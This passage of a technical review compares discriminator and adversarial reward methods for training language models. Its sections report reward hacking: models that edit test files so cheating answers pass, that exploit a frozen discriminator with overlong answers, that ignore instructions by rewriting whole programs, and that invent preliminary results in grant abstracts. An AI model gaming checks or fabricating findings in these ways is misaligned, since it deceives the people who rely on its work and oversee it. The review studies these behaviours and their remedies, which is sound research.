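and every wrong answer scores 0, because wrong answers never appear among the references. The right answer scores 0.83 when $a$ is 0.2 and 0.53 when $a$ is 0.9. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the size of the score doesn't matter, and the generator gets the same advantages as it would from a correctness check that returns 1 or 0. In this special case, a perfect discriminator is a correctness check.

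A real discriminator starts out far from perfect, but it can learn a useful score without being able to multiply. For example, $1234 \times 5678 = 7{,}006{,}652$. The product of two four-digit numbers has seven or eight digits, so the discriminator can reject a shorter answer. It can then learn that the last digit must be 2, because $4 \times 8 = 32$. Once the generator gets these right, only subtler errors distinguish its answers from the reference answers, so the discriminator has to learn a better test, such as whether the answer is close to $1200 \times 5700$.

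This sequence is only an illustration, as the experiments don't show which tests the discriminators learned. But answers with larger errors tended to score lower, and this relationship was stronger for larger discriminators. Towards the end of training, the discriminator's accuracy fell to around 50%, as expected. If 95% of the generated answers are right, even a perfect discriminator can identify only the remaining 5% as generated, so its accuracy on an equal mix of references and generated answers is 52.5%.

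This argument doesn't hold for tasks with many good answers. If the references use one correct method and the generator uses another, the discriminator can penalise the generator's correct answer. Training against a discriminator also can't remove errors that the discriminator doesn't detect. Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in Python programs, using only a discriminator's score as the reward. The model learned to make small edits like those of human programmers, but its fixes did not pass the tests more often.

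### Results on tasks with a hidden correctness check

Bou and colleagues tested RAL on three tasks where a program could check the answers, but they used the check only to measure progress:

- In the multiplication task, a generator with 0.6 billion parameters had to multiply two four-digit numbers.
- In Countdown-Code, a 1.7-billion-parameter generator had to reach a target number with three or four given numbers and write the solution in a Python file.
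- In the chemistry task, an 8-billion-parameter generator had to convert a text description of a molecule's structure into its formula.

The table gives scores on held-out questions with 95% confidence intervals. The smaller discriminator is the same size as the generator.

| Training | Multiplication | Countdown-Code | Chemical formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness check | 0.938 ± 0.017 | 0.858 ± 0.024 | 0.679 ± 0.033 |
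| Check multiplied by discriminator | 0.925 ± 0.018 | 0.854 ± 0.024 | 0.776 ± 0.029 |
| RAL, smaller discriminator | 0.861 ± 0.024 (0.6B) | 0.718 ± 0.031 (1.7B) | 0.773 ± 0.029 (8B) |
| RAL, larger discriminator | 0.949 ± 0.016 (4B) | 0.878 ± 0.023 (32B) | 0.816 ± 0.027 (32B) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.005 ± 0.008 | 0.449 ± 0.034 | 0.945 ± 0.016 |

On multiplication and Countdown-Code, RAL with a large discriminator did about as well as training with the correctness check. This result is stronger than RARO's and would be very useful if it held for tasks that no program can check, but there are several reasons to be careful.

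In two of the experiments, the discriminator's instructions partly explained what makes an answer correct. The multiplication instructions described a reference as an exact product, and the Countdown-Code instructions listed all the rules of a valid solution. A language model can use such descriptions directly, so these two experiments don't show what a discriminator can infer from the references alone. Chemistry is the cleaner test because its instructions repeated the question but did not otherwise explain what made a reference correct.

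RAL also trained for longer than the runs with a correctness check, because it has to learn its reward during training. With the larger discriminators, it took about 3,000 steps to match those runs on multiplication and 4,000 to exceed them on Countdown-Code. For every method, the table gives the best score from regular tests on the held-out questions, which overstates the performance of any method whose scores fluctuate. The intervals are about as wide as we would expect from 800 test questions alone, so they seem to leave out differences between training runs.

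The Countdown-Code figures are average rewards, not accuracies. A readable but wrong solution earns 0.2. If all solutions were readable, a score of 0.878 would mean that about 85% were right, and 0.718 would mean about 65%.

Supervised fine-tuning scored almost zero on multiplication because the fine-tuned model had to write the product immediately, without working it out. This shows how much reasoning helps, but a fairer comparison would be with a model fine-tuned on worked solutions. For chemical formulas, fine-tuning without reasoning scored 0.945, well ahead of everything else. Fine-tuning is therefore worth trying first when reference answers are available, since it takes much less compute and sometimes works better.

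RAL's advantage over the correctness check in chemistry is harder to explain. Bou and colleagues suggest that RAL helps by giving partial credit. If a generator is right 10% of the time, 43% of groups of eight answers contain no right one, and the generator can't learn from those groups if the check returns only 1 or 0. A discriminator can still score a nearly right formula above a badly wrong one. But multiplying the check by the discriminator's score also gives every wrong answer 0, and that version reached 0.776, almost the same as RAL with a discriminator of the same size. Partial credit can't explain that version's improvement over the check alone, so the run with the check alone may have gone badly.

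### Frozen and co-trained scorers

Two of these papers also tested whether the discriminator has to keep training. In the more direct test, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned a student, trained a discriminator on its answers, and then froze the discriminator while the student trained against it. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting the discriminator by writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, far longer than GPT-5-Chat's. When the discriminator kept training alongside the student, they saw no such exploitation over thousands of steps.

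The likely reason is that the frozen discriminator had learned from answers of normal length. If somewhat longer answers resembled GPT-5-Chat's more closely, the discriminator could have learned to give longer answers higher scores without ever seeing one that was much too long.

Bou and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, as the frozen scorer in their test. The generator had to write a research abstract without being told the subject, while the 5,000 reference abstracts were all medical or biomedical. Haiku, unlike the generator, was told this in its instructions. It compared each generated abstract with a real one, and the generator earned 1 if Haiku took its abstract for the real one and 0 otherwise.

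This run ended with 125 of 128 abstracts about microplastics in Pacific oysters. Haiku often classified them as real during training, but under a separate prompt that excluded ecology and environmental toxicology, it usually classified them as not clearly biomedical. With a co-trained discriminator instead, nearly all abstracts became biomedical. Their variety fell at first and then returned to about its original level.

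The scorers in this comparison differed in more than whether they kept training. The co-trained discriminator was a different model (Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters), judged abstracts one at a time, returned a probability instead of a yes or no, and had trained on the references. To isolate the effect of freezing, we would train that same discriminator on the references and then freeze it. Ye and colleagues' test comes much closer to this, so it is better evidence that co-training itself prevents some kinds of exploitation.

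### Grant abstracts that fool experts

In Bou and colleagues' last experiment, a generator with 32 billion parameters received the title of a U.S. National Institutes of Health (NIH) grant and wrote the abstract. The discriminator had 235 billion parameters. The references were about 20,000 real abstracts from the 2026 fiscal year, which the models were unlikely to have seen.

To test the results, people who held or were studying for a biomedical PhD read a title with one real and one generated abstract and tried to pick the generated one. Five language models did the same. The fooling rate is the share of comparisons in which the evaluator mistook the real abstract for the generated one, so 0.5 means the evaluator can't tell them apart.

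| Writer of the abstract | People fooled | Language models fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Generator before training | 0.44 | 0.04 at most |
| Generator after RAL | 0.55 ± 0.09 | 0.35 ± 0.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.37 ± 0.09 | 0.01 ± 0.03 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.27 ± 0.08 | 0.01 ± 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.21 ± 0.07 | 0.00 ± 0.03 |

After RAL, the experts did no better than chance at identifying the generated abstracts, but they had already found this hard with the untrained generator. If the figure of 0.44 is about as uncertain as the others, the gain of 0.11 has a margin of error of about 0.13, so training may not have made the abstracts any harder for people to identify. The results for the five language models are much clearer. These models almost always recognised the abstracts before training and failed about a third of the time afterwards. They had no part in training, so the generator had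 learned something more general than how to fool one discriminator.

The untrained generator fooled the experts more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash did, even though those models are generally much stronger. This suggests that the experts were judging something other than scientific quality, perhaps whether the abstract had the polished style they associate with AI. The frontier models also received only a prompt, without the thousands of examples that RAL used. The table therefore doesn't show that RAL makes a model better than a frontier model at planning research.

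Real grant abstracts usually cite preliminary findings, and a generator given only the title has to make them up because it has done no experiments. One generated abstract, for a proposed kidney injury treatment, claims that in the applicants' earlier experiments the treatment protected mice better than the most advanced drug in development. Another claims that the applicants discovered a gene's role in keeping blood stem cells young, and it fooled all five language models and most of the experts who read it.

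The reward encourages invented results, because an abstract with confident preliminary results looks more like the references than one stating that there are none, and the discriminator cannot check whether the experiments took place. Bou and colleagues describe the later abstracts as more coherent, with hypotheses that follow from the claimed findings and experiments that would test them. The writing may have improved, but the same training makes the false claims more convincing. Bou and colleagues propose giving both the generator and the discriminator real results to work from. The discriminator could then learn to penalise an abstract that contradicts the results, as long as the reference abstracts describe their own results accurately.

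### What the discriminator costs

GAD is fairly cheap. Training the largest student took 30 hours on 16 H100 graphics cards, which would cost $1,440 at $3 per card per hour. The 200,000 answers from GPT-5-Chat come to about 66 million tokens, which would add $660 at $10 per million. The total of about $2,100 is well below the earlier estimate of $7,500 for 60,000 human comparisons, but it excludes failed runs and the search for good settings.

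RAL's grant experiment was much larger. At two bytes per parameter, the discriminator's weights take up 470 gigabytes, compared with 64 for the generator's. Weight averaging requires a second copy of the discriminator, and training takes extra memory beyond that. But the discriminator writes only one token per abstract and isn't needed after training. The generator wrote 1,024 abstracts per step, or about 2 million in the first 2,000 steps, and nobody had to rate any of them for training.

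It is unclear whether such a large discriminator is necessary. Bou and colleagues chose it because larger discriminators had done better on the earlier tasks, but they report no grant runs with a smaller one. In GAD, a larger discriminator didn't help. A student with 3 billion parameters scored 48.9 with a discriminator of the same size and 47.8 with a 7-billion-parameter one. This may be because GAD updates the discriminator at every step, so a larger one can get too far ahead of the student, while RAL skips updates when the discriminator's accuracy is high.

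RAL and RARO were also unstable on open-ended writing. In the grant experiment, the discriminator's accuracy on new abstracts repeatedly fell and recovered, while its accuracy on old ones remained high. This suggests that the generator kept finding new weaknesses in the discriminator instead of returning to old ones. The fooling rate also fluctuated, so the result depends on when training stops. RARO's rewards on poetry rose and fell similarly. Without a correctness check, a team would need people or other language models to keep judging saved versions of the generator to find a good one, which brings back some of the grading the method was meant to avoid.

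Edison Scientific, the company that developed RAL, designed and ran these tests itself. It has published its code, data and settings, so other groups can repeat the work. The most useful replication would be a chemistry or Countdown-Code run with several random seeds, equal training time for every method, and no description of a correct answer in the discriminator's instructions.

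## Discriminators combined with, or replaced by, other rewards

While adversarial text training was out of favour, researchers found other ways to avoid paying for human ratings. They had language models rate the answers, chose tasks whose answers a program can check, or trained a model against its own earlier answers. To be useful now, a discriminator has to work better than these methods or improve them when combined with them.

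### Ratings by another model

Constitutional AI, a form of AI feedback that Anthropic introduced in 2022, has a model compare answers according to written principles. In 2023, Lee and colleagues found that training on AI preferences gave similar results to training on human preferences, according to *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026).

At the prices in *Balancing the Budget*, an AI label costs $0.001 to $0.01, and a human label costs 50 to 1,000 times as much. An AI model could make 60,000 comparisons for $60 to $600. Having it judge all 2 million outputs of a training run would cost $2,000 to $20,000, so a separate reward model is no longer essential.

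A generator trained on AI feedback learns whatever the judge overvalues. Damani and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to write stories from Reddit prompts. The generator earned a reward when Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, judged its story better than a human one. After training, more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories, and about 30% were overwritten.

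GPT-5.5, which was not used in training and received different instructions, still preferred these stories to those from every other method tested, so a second AI judge would not have revealed the problem. The researchers found it only when they counted features across 200 stories.

### Self-play fine-tuning

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Chen, Deng and colleagues introduced in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024), needs only the reference answers that supervised fine-tuning uses. In each round, the current model $q_t$ writes an answer $y$ to every prompt. A new copy $q$ then trains to tell these answers from the references $y^*$ by minimising

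$$-\log \sigma\left(\lambda \log \frac{q(y^* \mid x)}{q_t(y^* \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{q(y \mid x)}{q_t(y \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\lambda$ controls the size of the change. The new model writes the answers for the next round.

SPIN's loss has the same form as the loss for GAD's discriminator, but SPIN replaces the discriminator's score with $\lambda \log (q/q_t)$, which measures how much more probable an answer is under the new model $q$ than under the old model $q_t$. Learning to recognise the references therefore also makes the model more likely to write them. SPIN needs no separate discriminator or policy gradient.

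SPIN uses the same formula as direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train on preferences without a reward model. In DPO, a rater picks the winner of each pair, while SPIN always treats the reference as the winner.

If the new model minimises the loss perfectly, its distribution is proportional to

$$q_t(y \mid x) \left(\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

In the toy language, the references are 80% A and the untrained generator writes A half the time. One round with $\lambda = 1$ raises the generator's share of A to 80%. With $\lambda = 2$ it reaches only 67%, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ it overshoots to 94%. Once the generator matches the references, the ratio is 1 for every text and training stops.

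SPIN therefore has the same ideal end point as adversarial training, and it reproduces mediocre references just as faithfully. The loss depends only on the difference between its two terms, so the loss can fall while the reference answer becomes less probable, as long as the generated answer's probability drops even more.

### POLAR

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, trained a reward model called POLAR to recognise whether two texts come from the same language model. They collected text from 184 models, 78 of which were intermediate versions of a single model. For each prompt $x$, one model wrote two texts, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and another wrote a third, $y'$. Pretraining minimised

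$$-\log \sigma(r(x, y_1, y_2) - r(x, y_1, y'))$$

so that texts by the same model score higher together than texts by different models. As with a discriminator, the labels are free. But a discriminator learns to recognise one set of references, while POLAR learns to compare any two writers. It can stay frozen and score answers against a reference it has never seen.

Resembling a poor reference doesn't make an answer good, so Dou and colleagues then fine-tuned POLAR on 150,000 prompts, each with three answers that people had ranked. They used the best answer as the reference and trained POLAR to score the second-best above the worst. Only the pretraining is label-free, and POLAR also needs a reference answer for every prompt when it is used to train a generator.

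An experiment with InternLM3-8B, an open language model, separates the contributions of these ingredients. The table shows the model's average score on 20 benchmarks after training against different 7-billion-parameter reward models.

| Reward model | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 56.5 |
| Human rankings only | 59.7 |
| Human rankings and reference answers | 60.8 |
| Rankings, references and POLAR pretraining | 63.2 |

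Pretraining accounts for 2.4 of the 6.7 points gained, and human rankings alone account for 3.2. Supervised fine-tuning on the same reference answers brought no improvement, so the answers were more useful for the reward than for fine-tuning.

Pretraining the 7-billion-parameter version of POLAR took 175 hours on 912 H800 graphics cards. At $3 per card per hour, that is about $480,000, not counting the cost of generating 3.6 trillion tokens of training text. This is far more than most teams would save on human ratings, so POLAR makes sense mainly for those who can reuse a trained model.

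### Likelihood under a second model

Gorbett and Shirazi's Cross-Model Entropy needs neither references nor rankings. A second language model, the verifier, reads the generator's answer, and the reward is the average log-probability it gives to the tokens:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log v(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

If the verifier gives each of three tokens a probability of 0.5, the reward is $-0.69$. Lowering only the last probability to 0.01 reduces the reward to $-2.0$. The main experiments used a version that rewards each token separately.

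The idea is that a capable model finds good answers unsurprising. But predictable text isn't always good, and this reward favours a narrow range of it. For the total log-probability of an answer, the average reward is

$$\sum_y q(y) \log v(y) = -H(q) - \mathrm{KL}(q \parallel v)$$

where $H(q)$, the entropy, measures the variety of the generator's output and $\mathrm{KL}(q \parallel v)$ measures how far it is from the verifier's. The generator can raise its reward by moving closer to the verifier or by reducing its own variety. If the verifier writes A 80% of the time and B otherwise, a generator that matches it earns $-0.50$ on average, while one that always writes A earns $-0.22$. A retrained discriminator would penalise this loss of variety, but a frozen verifier rewards it.

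Gorbett and Shirazi describe the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model as a safeguard, but its weight is zero in their listed settings. They saw no collapse, but they trained for only one pass over 5,000 prompts and acknowledge that longer training might cause it.

The results are modest. Two language models judged answers to 805 prompts. The trained generators, which had 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, beat their untrained versions in 52.5% to 71.4% of comparisons, counting ties as half a win. One generator won 55.8% of comparisons even when its verifier had random parameters, compared with 70.0% with the best non-random verifier.

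The paper also claims that the method matches DPO without using preference labels, but its model won only 44.0% of direct comparisons with the DPO version. With 805 prompts, the standard error is at most 1.8 points, so this is a clear loss. Their win rates against a third model were closer, at 36.2% and 37.6%.

One answer shows how the reward can fail. When asked for the capital of Australia, the original model correctly answered Canberra. The trained model fluently but falsely added that Canberra is the country's largest city and lies on the northern coast.

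### What a correctness check leaves open

For code and mathematics, a program can often check the answer at almost no cost, but it checks only what it was written to test. If all eight answers in a group pass, the generator learns nothing from them, even if one is much easier to read.

When Damani and colleagues rewarded their bug-fixing model only for passing the tests, it learned to rewrite programs from scratch, despite instructions in its prompt not to. A programmer would then have to review a whole new program instead of a small change.

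A check can also reward cheating. In Countdown-Code, the number puzzle from the RAL experiments, the model returns both its solution and the file that tests it. A generator trained on the test result can get the full reward by editing the test file instead of solving the puzzle.

Damani and colleagues call their remedy VARL, for verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning. It multiplies the check's result, $c(x, y)$, which is 1 or 0, by a co-trained discriminator's score:

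$$R(x, y) = c(x, y) \, D(x, y)$$

A wrong answer gets no reward, however human it looks, and a correct answer gets more reward the more closely it resembles the references. The only generated answers used to train the discriminator are those that passed the correctness check. Otherwise the discriminator could tell generated answers from references by their mistakes, which the check already catches.

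### Why the product uses the raw score

A common alternative to the raw score is its logit, $\log \frac{D}{1 - D}$, which for a perfect discriminator equals $\log(p/q)$. The logit is negative whenever the score is below 0.5, so when it is multiplied by another reward, increasing that other reward lowers the product. The table compares three possible rewards for a bug fix, using made-up scores.

| Bug fix | Score | Check × score | Check × logit | Check + score |
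|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small edit, passes | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.41 | 1.6 |
| Complete rewrite, passes | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.20 | 1.1 |
| Small edit, fails | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

With the logit, a failed fix gets a higher reward than a correct rewrite. The expected reward has the same problem, because it is the pass rate multiplied by the average logit among passing answers. Against a perfect discriminator, the average logit is the negative of a divergence, so it can never be positive. In the toy language, it is $-0.22$ for the untrained generator. The expected reward would be $-0.22$ if every answer passed and $-0.11$ if only half did, so failing more often would raise it.

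Damani and colleagues also considered $\sqrt{D/(1-D)}$, which is always positive but has no upper limit. A score of 0.999 gives a reward of about 32, enough for one answer to dominate a batch. The raw score $D$ is also positive but cannot exceed 1.

Adding the check to the score, rather than multiplying the two, worked about as well for bug fixing but worse on Countdown-Code. Suppose a hack always passes the check and scores 0.1, while an honest attempt passes 20% of the time and scores 0.9 when it does. Multiplying gives the honest attempt an average reward of 0.18 and the hack 0.1. Adding gives the hack 1.1, and the honest attempt averages less than that unless its failures also score at least 0.9.

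### What VARL changed

On bug fixing, VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about as much as training on the tests alone did, and its edits closely matched human fixes in size.

For stories, the "check" was the Gemini judge's verdict, so the experiment combined a discriminator with AI feedback. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, slightly less than the judge's reward alone did. Its stories were more varied, and closer to human ones in features such as genre, tone and pacing. The comparison of features favours VARL somewhat, because its discriminator took descriptions of each story's tone and style as input and so trained on some of the features that the test measured.

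VARL's largest effect was on cheating. On Countdown-Code, it raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, and only 1% of its answers earned the reward by cheating. With the check alone, more than 96% did, even with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The strongest penalty tested had a weight of 0.01, so an answer that had become a thousand times more probable lost only 0.07 in reward. The penalty may also have been weak because a cheating answer shares most of its text with an honest one.

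The scores a perfect discriminator would give explain part of this result. The references came from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, and 10% of them contained hacks. If 90% of the generator's passing answers are hacks, a perfect discriminator gives a hack a score of $0.1/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1$ and an honest solution a score of 0.9. This fits the training run, where cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell to almost nothing.

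But the same formula gives hacks a score of 0.91 once they make up only 1% of passing answers, because they are then rarer than in the references. In theory, this would increase cheating again. The generator may have written too few hacks by then to learn from them, but that isn't guaranteed. Anyone using VARL to prevent cheating should first remove cheating from the references.

### A fixed discriminator as an extra term

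Qian, An and colleagues (2025), in *AAPA*, added a discriminator to existing training methods without co-training it. They adapted POLAR to compare the generator's answer $y$ with a stored answer $y^*$ from a much larger model, sentence by sentence. The score lies between $-1$ and 1, and training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{base}} - \lambda \, \mathbb{E}[D(x, y^*, y)]$$

where $L_{\text{base}}$ is the loss of the method it extends, such as supervised fine-tuning or GRPO with a correctness check. They recommend a $\lambda$ between 0.0001 and 0.01.

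Adversarially Anchored Preference Alignment is not adversarial training, despite its name, because the discriminator is not updated as the generator changes. The generator could learn to exploit it, as GAD's student did with a frozen discriminator, although the low weight on the discriminator's score reduces the reward for doing so.

The table gives average scores on two tests of instruction following.

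| Training | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 74.1 | 86.9 |
| GRPO with AAPA | 79.6 | 88.2 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 77.4 | 89.8 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO, both with AAPA | 79.9 | 90.7 |

The paper's headline gains of 5.8 and 3.8 points include the benefit of fine-tuning, because they compare the last row with the first. Measured against the same two stages without AAPA, the gains are 2.5 and 0.9 points.

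Qian and colleagues also tried adding the discriminator's raw output to the correctness reward. This lowered instruction following from 76.3 to 68.5, while a separate loss term raised it to 78.9. As with the summed reward on Countdown-Code, the generator may have been giving up correctness for resemblance.

### A discriminator alongside preference data

*Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces GANPO, which adds an adversarial regulariser to preference training and so still needs pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In the experiments these pairs came from UltraFeedback, a collection of AI ratings, but human choices would work the same way.

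DPO and similar methods keep a model close to its starting version by comparing token probabilities. Jiang and colleagues argue that this is a crude measure, since "Hi there" and "Hit there" differ by one letter but not in a way that preserves the meaning. GANPO instead compares hidden states, the vectors that a model computes in its last layer as it reads a text. The model and its frozen starting version both read the same answers, and discriminators learn to tell their hidden states apart. One discriminator handles preferred answers and another handles rejected ones. The model then trains on

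$$L = L_{\text{preference}} + \lambda L_{\text{adversarial}}$$

where the second term falls as its hidden states become harder to distinguish from the starting model's. The "real" examples are therefore the starting model's own hidden states, not human text. Because hidden states are continuous, backpropagation can pass the discriminators' signal straight to the model, as it does for images.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test that compares answers with those of a GPT-4 model, GANPO raised length-adjusted win rates by 0.7 to 2.2 points over DPO and a related method, SimPO. Each gain is small, since the standard error of one such win rate is about 1.6 points, but GANPO scored higher in all four comparisons.

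GANPO improved answers more when they were sampled at high temperatures. At a temperature of 1.5, its discriminator's scores correlated at 0.59 with those of a strong reward model, compared with 0.14 for an ordinary reward model trained on the same preferences. The discriminator may be good at recognising broken text, but it can't supply preferences missing from the data.

### Choosing a reward

If a program can check the answers, that check should come first, and a discriminator is worth adding when style matters or the check is easy to cheat. If no program can check them but a language model can judge the task, AI feedback is cheap enough to try before any adversarial method, as long as the variety of the outputs is measured and people read some of them. If the main resource is a set of good answers, supervised fine-tuning is the natural baseline and SPIN is a fairly simple next step. A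 co-trained discriminator makes more sense when the answers require reasoning that the references leave out. If only prompts are available, Cross-Model Entropy is an option, but the evidence for it is limited to small models.

In the last column of the table, "likely" marks weaknesses that follow from a method's design but that its experiments did not demonstrate.

| Reward | Human input | Compute | What it measures | How a generator can exploit it |
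|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Thousands of comparisons, and more as outputs change | Training a reward model, then one score per output | What raters prefer | Raters' shortcuts, such as a liking for copied sentences |
| AI feedback | Instructions for the judge | One judgement per output, or a reward model | What the judge prefers | Features the judge overvalues, such as an ominous tone |
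| Correctness check | Tests or known answers | Usually very little | Whether the answer passes | Editing the tests |
| Co-trained discriminator (GAD, RAL) | Reference answers, or a stronger model to write them | Training a second network, sometimes larger than the generator | Resemblance to the references | Convincing claims it cannot check, such as invented findings |
| SPIN | Reference answers | New answers each round and a frozen copy of the model | How far the model favours references over its earlier answers | Likely: making both answers less probable |
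| POLAR | 150,000 ranked examples and a reference for each prompt | About 160,000 GPU-hours of pretraining, but little to reuse | Similarity to the reference, adjusted to human rankings | Likely: superficial resemblance to the reference |
| Cross-Model Entropy | None beyond what went into the verifier | One pass of the verifier per answer | How predictable the answer is | Fluent falsehoods; likely also a few very predictable answers |
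| VARL | A check and reference answers | The check and a co-trained discriminator | Resemblance to the references among answers that pass | Likely: hacks that also appear in the references |
| AAPA | A check or reference answers, plus a stronger model's answers | One pass of a fixed discriminator per answer | The original objective plus similarity to the stored answers | Likely: blind spots of the frozen discriminator |
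| GANPO | Preference pairs, from people or a model | Two discriminators and a frozen copy of the model | Preferences, plus closeness to the starting model's hidden states | Likely: biases in the preference data |
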